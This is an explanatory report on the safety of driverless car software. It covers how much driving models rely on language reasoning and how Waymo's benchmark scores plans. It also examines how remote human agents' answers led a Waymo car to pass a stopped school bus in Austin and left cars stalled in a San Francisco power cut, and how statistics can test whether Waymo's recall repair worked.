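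Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, adjusted how much the explanation counts. Alpamayo 1.5 refines its path in several small steps. At each step, they computed the next adjustment with the explanation (u₁) and without it (u₀), then combined the two:

u = u₀ + w(u₁ − u₀)

A weight w of 0 removes the explanation's influence, and a weight of 1 gives the original model. A small controller was also trained to choose w at every step. The table shows the results of 300 simulated drives with each setting. A drive passed if the car stayed on the road and caused no collision.

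| Weight on the explanation | Drives passed | Collisions the car caused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

The explanations seem to have helped, since removing them led to more collisions, but following them fully did not work best. The differences are small, and each setting was tested only once per scene, so some of them may be due to chance.

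### Scores on Waymo's test of rare scenes

Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving for rare scenes, and the resulting public dataset has become a common test for end-to-end driving models. A model receives camera images, a route instruction and the car's recent motion, and plans the next five seconds of driving. Xu and colleagues introduced the rater feedback score to grade these plans.

For each scene, human raters choose three possible paths and give each a score from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and subtract two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Several faults together can cost extra. A model's plan gets a rated path's full score if it stays close enough to that path. Otherwise the score shrinks:

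score = s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score for the path, and r is the model's distance from that path divided by the permitted distance. This ratio is calculated separately for sideways and lengthwise distance, and r is the larger of the two. At higher speeds, the model's plan can be up to 1.8 metres to the side of the path and 7.2 metres ahead or behind after five seconds. If the plan exceeds either limit by 20%, a score of 10 falls to 6.3. The final score uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and is never below 4.

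| System | Writes or uses language | Score on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller | Yes | 8.135 |
| GGDriver | No | 8.110 |
| DriveMA | Yes | 8.079 |
| RAP, two models combined | No | 8.043 |
| Poutine, the 2025 challenge winner | Yes | 7.986 |

The top two systems are only 0.025 points apart, and one of them uses no language. A system can therefore score highly without language, although language may still help on particular scenes. Scores also fall on the hardest scenes. A smaller version of the model in *DriveMA* (2026) scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on a set of scenes that Waymo hand-picked as especially challenging.

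KE:SAI's small model is further evidence that language is not essential. It has 68 million parameters and uses only a front camera, yet it did better than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator. It learned from about 1,800 hours of public driving data, while Alpamayo 1 learned from 80,000. About seven of KE:SAI's hours came from the simulator's own training scenes, which may have given it an advantage there.

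Waymo's test would be poor at detecting the school bus fault. An illegal manoeuvre with no other fault loses only two points, so it could score 8, close to the best systems' average. The dataset's special-vehicle category lists only emergency vehicles, although school buses could appear in other categories. Most importantly, a five-second plan cannot show whether a car that has stopped for a bus will stay stopped for a minute. A car that should stay still could creep forward 3.6 metres in those five seconds and still get full marks for waiting.

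### Broad knowledge against ease of correction

The best argument for models with broad knowledge is that nobody can record or write a rule for every hazard. A model trained on internet data might recognise a fallen tree across its lane and work out that it can cross a dashed line to get round it, even if no car in the fleet has encountered one. Understanding AI reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a related reason for abandoning separate hand-written components, saying that "codifying human values was really difficult". A network can learn from examples how much room to give a nervous cyclist, which is hard to specify as a number.

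Philip Koopman expects end-to-end systems to do better in ordinary driving but to be "unruly" when engineers try to correct unusual cases. With a separate planner, Waymo could make its cars wait for school buses by changing the order of two priorities. With a single network, engineers would usually have to add examples and retrain it. Because the same internal numbers affect every situation, the correction could change the car's behaviour in other situations too. Elluswamy also said that Tesla's older approach was much easier to debug, which supports Koopman on this point.

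Hand-written rules can also cause unexpected behavior, as the rule about priority vehicles did around school buses. Seo and Joa's controller also shows that developers can change how a trained model drives without retraining it, though their method improved driving in general rather than correcting a specific fault. The benchmarks don't settle the dispute, because they score finished models and don't measure how much work it takes to fix a single mistake.

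Waymo has compromised by training its model end to end but keeping a readable list of objects and a separate layer that checks each path. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single model like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car cannot reload and try again. Engineers can add a firm rule about school buses to the checking layer, but the rule still depends on the system reading the bus's lamps correctly.

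Koopman suggested that a switch to end-to-end learning was behind Waymo's school bus failures, but made clear that this was speculation. Waymo had by then disclosed that it trains its driving model end to end, but not that it had switched to this method shortly before the failures began. Koopman noted that Waymo had created extra training data about school buses, which is how engineers would correct an end-to-end model. They would also do this to correct a separate perception network that misread the buses' lamps, so it does little to support his suggestion.

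## When the car asks a remote human what it is looking at

When a driverless car's software can't determine what its cameras show, it can send a question to a person in an office, perhaps thousands of miles away. That person can judge scenes the software rarely encounters, but a wrong answer can override a correct decision by the software.

### What the person sees and can answer

The software starts the exchange. Waymo's remote agents answer questions one at a time, usually from a different car each time, rather than watching over particular cars. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent gets live video from the car's exterior cameras, which the agent can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. A typical question is which lane an odd arrangement of cones is meant to close. The agent can answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest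 cases, propose a path. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits.

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Aurora's driverless lorries follow a suggestion only if they can do so safely, and pull off the road if nobody answers, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Motional told Markey that its cars send a proposed plan with the request, and the agent approves it or suggests another. Tesla goes beyond advice by allowing its staff, as a last resort, to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

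In its reply to Markey, Waymo says its cars may request help with an ambiguous scene even when the software could confidently proceed. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software usually resolves the question first. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Roughly half work in the Philippines, but only a US team handles the most complex tasks, such as collisions. After the crash in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

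Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the software can reject what an agent tells it. In one of the company's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car could check that suggestion because its own sensors had detected the cyclist. An answer to a factual question is much harder to check, because the car's software was already uncertain about that fact when it asked.

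How often people intervene is unknown. All seven companies refused to disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lamps were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The road has two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no median, so traffic in both directions had to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

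An empty Waymo car approaching the school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. Three other vehicles then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle drove past on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

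The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's trade report, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far. The agent gave the wrong answer just before the illegal pass, but the investigators have not explained why, or why that answer was enough to make the car move. They have since added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to the investigation, according to Talk1370 (2026), a local radio station. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

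### How one answer cancelled a correct stop

The car had stopped for the bus while other drivers went past. After a one-word answer from the agent, it no longer treated the bus as a reason to stay stopped. Waymo's recall repair could not help, because it keeps a car still only while the software registers the bus's signals as on.

The software's ability to reject unsafe advice did not help either. Waymo says its cars reject suggested paths that are unsafe under current conditions, but the lane past the bus may well have been clear, and the agent had just ruled out the bus's signals, the only other reason to wait.

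Several things could have led the agent to the wrong answer, and the NTSB has established little about any of them.

| Possible factor | What the NTSB has established | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | The exact question and answer | How the agent understood the question, and whether "unsure" was an option |
| Video quality | Clear weather and daylight at the scene | What the agent's screen showed |
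| Time pressure | Nothing | How long the agent took, and how many other questions were waiting |
| Other traffic | Four vehicles passed the bus before the answer | Whether the agent noticed them |
| Rarely having to answer "yes" | Nothing | How often "yes" is the right answer to this question |

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. The car could not tell whether a "no" meant that the agent took the vehicle for some other bus, or recognised a school bus but missed the lamps and arms. The question also left out what would happen next. Motional's method, in which the agent approves a plan, would have made the stakes clearer, because an agent asked "May I drive past this bus?" has more reason to look closely than one asked to describe it.

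Even in good weather, a weak connection can blur or freeze the video. A still image might show the flashing lamps while they are dark, though it would still show the stop arms. The three vehicles that overtook the bus passed between it and the Waymo and could have briefly hidden the arms. The agent could have rewound the video to check, but that takes time.

Neither a slow connection nor an agent without an American driving licence is a likely explanation, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked about both. The agent was in Michigan, and the agents with foreign licences work abroad. Waymo says the typical one-way delay to its American centres is about 150 milliseconds, which matters little when a bus has been standing still with its arms out for several seconds. The connection may still have been unusually bad that morning.

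Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and bars them from live work immediately after a mistake until they have retrained. An outsider can't tell whether the incentive to be fast or the incentive to be careful has more influence on an agent with a queue of questions.

The passing traffic may have misled the agent too. Four drivers going past a bus would be fair evidence in most places that its signals were off, but weaker evidence in Austin, where drivers illegally pass stopped school buses thousands of times a year.

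The agent may also have been used to answering "no". People miss hazards more often when hazards are rare, as in the dashcam experiments, and an agent who mostly sees parked or moving school buses would be in a similar position. Waymo could mix recorded school bus stops into its agents' ordinary work so that they got used to answering "yes" too. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

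### How often a "no" is wrong

How far a car should trust a "no" depends on how sure it was before it asked. Let p be the probability, before the answer, that the bus's signals are on. Let m be the probability that the agent says "no" when they are on, and f the probability that the agent says "yes" when they are off. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are on despite a "no" is

pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

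The rates in this table are invented for illustration, since no company publishes real ones. In every case f is 2%.

| Probability that the signals are on, before the answer | After a "no" from an agent who misses 2% | After a "no" from an agent who misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 9% |
| 90% | 16% | 48% |
| 99% | 67% | 91% |

In the top row, the car has stopped for something that is probably harmless, and a "no" from the agent is almost always right. In the bottom row, the software rates it nearly certain that the signals are on, so a "no" is more likely to be the agent's mistake than the car's. Software that discards its own estimate once the agent answers treats all four rows alike. Waymo has not disclosed how its software combined its estimate with the agent's answer on East Oltorf Street, or what that estimate was.

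The formula also assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the car's. But both rely on the same cameras, so glare that confuses the software may confuse the agent as well. In that case, the agent's "no" is even weaker evidence than the table suggests.

Ordinary quality checks could easily fail to detect the problem. Suppose agents answer 10,000 questions about school buses, 500 of them about buses with their signals on, and miss the signals in 10% of those 500. They could be right about 98% of the time overall and still tell 50 cars that they could pass loading buses. A supervisor who reviewed 100 answers at random would have a 60% chance of finding none of those 50 mistakes. Supervisors would do better to review every "no" given to a car that had already stopped for a school bus.

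### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the service's early days.

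Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that when a car asks a remote human a question, it waits for an answer. This worked until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

A queue like this can form quickly once demand exceeds capacity. Suppose 20 agents are available and each takes 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can handle 40 a minute. At 35 questions a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes for an answer. Cars in different places normally need help at different times, which keeps demand fairly steady, but a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help with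 the same question at once.

In the affected area, 829 Waymo cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 p.m. Some news reports counted each stop as a separate car and said more than 1,500 cars had stalled. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes such as traffic. More than 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff, tow trucks or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. The figures don't show how long the stops lasted, and Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

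The city's account is more alarming. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars that were no longer taking new passengers could still be stuck at junctions.

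The backlog does not explain everything, because a Waymo was already in the way when the first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. The city had also struggled to reach the company during an earlier emergency, in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response.

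Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden surges in questions about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. This works well for a power cut, because one message to the fleet replaces hundreds of identical answers. It does little for surges in which each car might face a different obstacle, such as after an earthquake. Waymo told supervisors that it could add agents to match demand and had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no figures, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

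Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and offers fewer cars when their workload is high. This limits demand on the agents before a queue forms, but it also means fewer rides. Missy Cummings argued after the power cut that regulators should set rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

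### Safeguards and what they cost in blocked roads

Any safeguard against wrong answers from remote humans will keep some cars stopped for longer. A car in Austin moved because of an answer it should have treated as possibly wrong, but stopped cars also caused trouble in San Francisco, where they blocked roads because they would not move without an answer.

| Safeguard | Main weakness | Cost in blocked roads |
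|---|---|---|
| Ask a second agent to confirm a "no" | Both agents may make the same mistake | Usually a few seconds, but much more when agents are busy |
| Refuse to move while the software detects a stop arm | Fails if the software misses the arm | Low, unless the detection is false or the arm is stuck |
| Keep waiting after a "no" until the scene changes | The scene may not change | Low at most school buses, very high at dark signals |

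A second opinion helps most if the second agent does not know the first one's answer. In the earlier example, the car was 90% sure that the bus's signals were on. After a "no" from an agent who misses 10% of active signals, the chance that they were on would still be 48%. A second, independent "no" would cut that chance to 9%. If the second agent repeats half of the first one's misses because both watch the same poor video, the chance would fall only to 32%. Waymo could limit the extra work by asking for a second opinion only when the first answer would let a car proceed after stopping for a possible school bus.

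A rule that kept the car stopped while its software detected a stop arm would take the decision away from the agent. It might have prevented the pass on East Oltorf Street, where both arms were out in daylight, but only if the software had recognised them. The car's question suggests that the software was somewhat uncertain about the signals. If a bus broke down with its arm out, the rule could also strand the car until someone came to move it.

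Waiting by default is the simplest protection at a school bus, because most stops are short and the bus then folds in its arms and leaves. Suppose a car waits one more minute after every "no", and that a minute is always long enough for the children to board. With the same agent and 10,000 questions, the total added delay depends heavily on how likely the signals were to be on.

| Probability that the signals are on, before the answer | Illegal passes prevented | Unnecessary waiting | Waiting per pass prevented |
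|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 155 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 900 | 16 hours | 1 minute |

The car should therefore wait, whatever the agent says, if it has detected the signals with fairly high confidence, but it can reasonably accept a "no" if its confidence is low. It can act on a "yes" at once in both cases, because a mistaken "yes" usually causes only a short delay.

Waiting for an answer is a good default only when the reason for waiting will soon end. It would be a poor choice at a dark traffic light, which may stay dark all night. The car already has a safe rule it can follow there without an answer, which is to treat the intersection as a four-way stop.

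Even a short wait can do harm in the wrong place. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which stopped driverless cars blocked traffic and emergency crews, and argued that stopping is not always safe. One case was a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, when a Waymo blocked an ambulance. A police officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more to take control and drive it into a car park, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

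A car waiting for a stopped school bus may likewise have to make room for an ambulance. That exception would have to let the car pull aside but not pass the bus, because a broader rule about getting out of the way has already caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

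## Testing whether a repair worked, and limiting service until it has

Waymo finished installing its school bus repair on 17 November 2025, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes how a Waymo in Austin drove through an opposing lane on 19 December as a child prepared to cross to a bus with its stop arm out. On 12 January a car passed a bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB lists another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

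News reports give the number of Austin violations as 19, 20 or 24, mainly because they stopped counting at different dates. *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* (The Truth About Cars) gives 20, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) gives 24.

| Violations in Austin | Counted up to | Since the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 14 November 2025 | 0 |
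| 20 | 1 December 2025 | 1 |
| 24 | Mid-January 2026 | 5 |

Some small discrepancies remain. The 20th citation may have been for an earlier incident, which would leave four since the repair. Blad gives a total of 23 in late January. The total of 24 may not include the incident of 14 January, because the district described one on 12 January as the latest. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses* mentions an incident on 19 January, but the month is probably wrong, because that day was a public holiday when American schools normally close and the description closely matches the incident of 19 December.

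Almost a year later, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) still gave the Austin total as 19 and also reported NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the repair. All 19 happened before Waymo had finished installing the repair, but a reader could easily conclude that most of them happened afterward.

The early figures suggest a modest improvement at best. Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the repair, then five in two months, or about 0.9 per school week if holidays took up three weeks. At the earlier rate, there would likely have been about eight in that time, with roughly a one-in-six chance of five or fewer. Waymo was also expanding its service area in Austin, so its cars may have been meeting more buses.

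The November update and the December recall were the same repair, though Koopman counts them as two failed attempts to fix the problem. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA describes software that every affected car already had, so the recall did not change how the cars drove.

### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December the Austin school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, told Ekbatani that staff did everything Waymo asked, but that "another two or three violations" followed.

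The session may still have helped despite those violations, because engineers have to label recordings, train the software on them and check the result before any car benefits, which probably takes weeks. Seven kinds of bus would give the perception system more examples of how lamps and stop arms can look.

But a parking lot is a poor place to test the fault in the recall report, in which a waiting car drove on to get out of another vehicle's way. Engineers would have to stage that situation, for example by putting a city bus behind the waiting car. Hafezizadeh said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, which is consistent with a car recognising the signals but leaving too soon. He also said some did not stop at all. Better recordings might help with the cars that did not stop.

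### What the recall query means

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. They make up nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). In a recall query, the agency examines whether an earlier recall fixed the defect, so opening one does not mean it has found that the repair failed. The agency may then press the company for a new or wider recall, or close the case.

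NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the repair does not show whether the repair reduced their rate, because the periods before and after it differ greatly in length. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were 30 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the repair and 40 in the 36 school weeks after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the repair, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about half. If the fleet had also grown, the rate per car would have fallen further.

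The statement also suggests that NHTSA knows of many incidents that are not public. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 violations by the time Waymo completed the repair. If NHTSA counted them all and most incidents happened after the repair, there must have been at least 26 more. The public record contains only about ten: five or six in Austin by mid-January, up to three more in Atlanta by the end of that month, and one in Austin on 25 March.

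NHTSA marked its totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. The filing lists eight citations from Austin's school district. These may be the citations issued since the repair, which would roughly match the district's own counts, but that is a guess.

Waymo responded that it had "received no citations since March". This could be true even if NHTSA is right about the majority, because the later incidents may have happened mostly between November and March, or in places where nobody issued a citation. Waymo found the first event listed in its recall report through its own monitoring, and that event led to no citation. Los Angeles's school district told Blad that it had no documented violations by Waymo cars, but this may only mean that nobody was recording them.

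### Why crash rates are the wrong measure

Waymo has often answered criticism about school buses by citing its crash record. In a statement that Koopman quotes, the company said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. Even if this is true, it gives almost no information about how the cars behave around school buses.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Suppose there are 4,000 encounters a week, that the cars illegally pass 1% of the buses, and that one illegal pass in 10,000 hits a child. The cars would make 40 illegal passes a week but hit a child once every 250 weeks on average. At their October 2025 pace of about two million miles a week, they would drive 500 million miles in that time, so the collision would barely change their overall crash rate.

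Koopman adds that Waymo drove most of its miles with earlier versions of its software. A good record with those versions is weak evidence about a fault that a new release introduced.

A more useful measure is the number of illegal passes divided by the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the second number, called the exposure, for each car. It also asked where each car had operated, which would help it compare cities. Waymo has not published the figures. Its published reply to a separate NHTSA investigation, into its cars' behaviour around schools, leaves the number of complaints, reports and claims blank, presumably because the company asked for confidentiality.

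Even with full access, counting encounters takes care. A car across a median may have no duty to stop, and one stuck behind other stopped cars has no chance to pass. Including such encounters would make the failure rate look lower than it is. A car that mistakes a school bus for an ordinary lorry may not record an encounter, so the company's logs could omit the worst failures from the counts of both passes and encounters. Austin's cameras avoid part of this problem because they are on the buses and record a violation whatever the car has detected.

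### How many correct stops are enough

Suppose a repaired fleet meets n stopped school buses and waits correctly for every one. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the encounters are independent, the probability of no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that remains reasonably plausible, set this to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, which gives

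p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n encounters without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The table applies the rule to a fleet that meets 4,000 stopped buses a week.

| Encounters without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Illegal passes a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 12 |
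| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.2 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.04 |

A four-hour session in a parking lot might produce 100 stops, far too few to reliably detect a fault that appears once in 1,000. A national fleet could reach 10,000 stops in under three weeks, but 300,000 would take a year and a half. Any failure during testing raises the upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is about 4.7/n after one failure in n stops and about 10.5/n after five.

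The rule also assumes that the software stays the same. After a major update, engineers have to start counting again or have a good reason to believe that the update did not affect how the car behaves around school buses. Engineers might easily have thought that Waymo's August 2025 change to its predictions was irrelevant to school bus stops.

A large number of easy encounters can also hide a failure in the difficult ones. Suppose only 50 of 10,000 encounters involve another priority vehicle waiting behind the car. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03% for all encounters but 6% for those 50. Engineers therefore need to test the rare combination directly, by replaying recorded failures in simulation, varying the positions of the vehicles and staging the scene on a closed track. Ordinary driving is better for finding problems nobody anticipated.

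Waymo's statement about citations is more informative if we apply the rule of three to weeks instead of encounters. Between the start of April and early November 2026, Austin had roughly 20 school weeks. If there were no violations in that time, the rate was probably below 3/20, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it was in autumn 2025. This assumes that the cameras and police worked as before and that Waymo's cars met at least as many buses. If those assumptions hold, the improvement in Austin is large and very unlikely to be luck.

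But the November repair probably wasn't solely responsible for any improvement, because violations continued for months after it. Later changes may have been decisive. NHTSA could therefore find the original remedy inadequate even if the cars now behave well.

### Are Waymo's cars better than human drivers at this?

In January 2026, Peña said Waymo was "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers", according to Blad. Koopman used Austin's figures to reach the opposite conclusion. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars there, or 12 for every 100 cars. The district had issued just over 7,000 citations to all drivers in an area with about 700,000 residents and two cars per household. Koopman puts that at roughly one citation for every 100 cars.

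Both figures come from the same cameras, which strengthens the comparison, but a driverless taxi is on the road much more than a private car. NHTSA's October 2025 figures of 2,000 cars and two million miles a week imply about 1,000 miles per car each week, while an ordinary American car covers perhaps 250. Adjusting for mileage would cut Koopman's gap from 12:1 to about 3:1.

Encounters with stopped buses would be a better basis for comparison than miles. Austin has 519 buses. If each makes 40 stops a day and meets three vehicles at each stop, there would be about 5.3 million encounters over 85 school days, and 7,000 violations would be a rate of 0.13%. Waymo's rate would depend on how many stopped buses each of its 200 cars met.

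| Stopped buses met per car per school day | Waymo's encounters | Illegal passes per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3,400 | 0.71% |
| 0.5 | 8,500 | 0.28% |
| 1 | 17,000 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 51,000 | 0.05% |

The same 24 violations could make Waymo anywhere from five times worse than human drivers to almost three times better, depending on how often its cars encounter school buses. Waymo has referred to "thousands" of encounters a week. If its roughly 3,000 cars had 5,000 a week in total, each car would meet a bus about once every three school days, and Waymo's violation rate would be about three times the human one. The fleet would need about 16,000 encounters a week to match human drivers. However, Austin's cars may meet more buses than the fleet average. The human rate is also a guess, and if only one vehicle met the bus at each stop, it would be 0.4%, about the same as Waymo's at 5,000 encounters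 a week. The public figures establish neither Peña's claim nor Koopman's 12-to-1 gap.

Human drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, or more than 230,000 times a day over a 180-day school year, according to a survey-based national figure from state directors of pupil transport that Blad quotes. This total cannot be compared with Waymo's 24 violations without knowing how many times human drivers and Waymo's cars each encountered school buses.

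Koopman also argues that people learn from their citations, because about 98% of the drivers who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only one driver in 100 gets a citation in a semester, about 99% would avoid another even if the first had taught them nothing. Ekbatani says violations have fallen from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 since the district started using its current cameras in 2024, which could be a sign of learning. But Koopman's source gives the 7,000 as the total for one semester, and if that is right, violations may not have fallen.

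It is unclear whether a fleet's repeat offences should be counted against each car or against the software the cars share. Counting them against the software is more accurate when the fault is in the software, because every car has it. Most of Waymo's 200 cars had no violation, but the software had 24, and a person with that record would probably lose their licence. Because the software is shared, one successful update corrects every car at once, which no number of citations can do for human drivers.

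### Safer on average, or careful every time

Waymo and Koopman also disagree about what self-driving cars should have to achieve. Waymo emphasises lower average harm in its public statements and seems to give weight to the same comparison in its internal decisions. According to the recall report, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began analysing the "comparative safety risk" after approving the urgent software change, and its Safety Board considered how often human drivers improperly pass school buses before deciding on a recall.

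Koopman wants a self-driving car to be at least as safe in any specific situation as a careful and competent human driver would be. If the car can't meet that standard in some situation, the company should restrict the car's operational design domain to exclude it.

The argument for judging by the average is that it counts everyone who gets hurt. Suppose that over some distance human drivers injure 100 people and self-driving cars injure 20, including two children at school buses whom careful drivers would not have hit. Keeping the cars off the road until the fault is fixed would spare those two children but lead to 80 more injuries overall.

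Koopman would reply that a company can keep most of that benefit without accepting the two injuries, by keeping its cars away from school buses until it has fixed the fault. The children who bear this risk also never chose to ride in the car. Human drivers can't excuse passing a school bus by pointing to an otherwise excellent record.

Koopman's standard is also easier to apply to a single event, because an investigator can watch one video and judge whether a careful driver would have waited. Measuring an average takes many millions of miles of driving. The choice of standard matters in the East Oltorf Street case, where five other vehicles passed the same bus. The Waymo did no worse than most of the traffic around it, but it clearly fell short of a careful driver.

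Koopman's standard has a weakness, because it depends on what counts as a situation. If engineers divide driving finely enough, even an excellent driver will do worse than a careful one in some situation, perhaps at a bus half hidden by a lorry at dusk. Applied strictly, the standard could keep a much safer system off the road for years. Koopman partly avoids this by concentrating on clear-cut situations that a reasonable driver would have well under control. A school bus with its red lamps flashing in daylight is clearly one of them.

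### Pausing during school hours

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., a little over eight hours a day. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. Atlanta's schools also asked for a pause during pick-up and drop-off times. The districts had little power to compel a pause. Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Blad that federal law centres on vehicle standards, which leaves the behaviour of computerised drivers to state legislatures.

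Waymo has accepted limits on its service for other faults, including those at freeway construction zones and flooded roads. One difference in the school bus case is that Waymo believed it had already fixed the problem when it announced the recall, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. That was a reasonable argument against limiting service in early December, but a much weaker one by mid-January.

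A pause also adds risk, because some passengers would ride with human drivers instead. Suppose it removed 60,000 Waymo miles a week in Austin, and human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's one. If people drove all those miles instead, there would be about 0.18 more injury crashes a week, or one every five or six weeks. At the earlier rate of 1.5 illegal passes a week, about one pass in eight would have to injure a child for the pause to prevent as many injuries as it caused. The 25 passes without a collision make such a high risk unlikely.

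That calculation treats all injuries as equal. If hitting a child counts ten times as much as an average injury crash, the pause is worthwhile if at least about one pass in 80 injures a child, and the record cannot rule that out. The calculation also overstates the harm a pause would do, because robotaxis drive some miles empty and nobody would need to replace those. The case for a full pause is therefore uncertain when judged by average harm, but by Koopman's standard, Waymo should have either paused or found another way to keep its cars from passing buses.

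Koopman also suggested putting safety drivers back in cars that operate near school buses. This would be expensive, but it would let Waymo keep collecting encounters with someone there to brake. A full pause prevents illegal passes, but it also keeps Waymo from recording the correct stops that could show whether the repair works.

### Stopping for every stopped bus

A narrower restriction, also on Koopman's list, is to treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its signals seem to show. The car would then only need to recognise a large yellow bus, which is much easier than reading its lamps. If the rule also overrode remote agents' answers, an agent who missed the lamps could not send the car past the bus.

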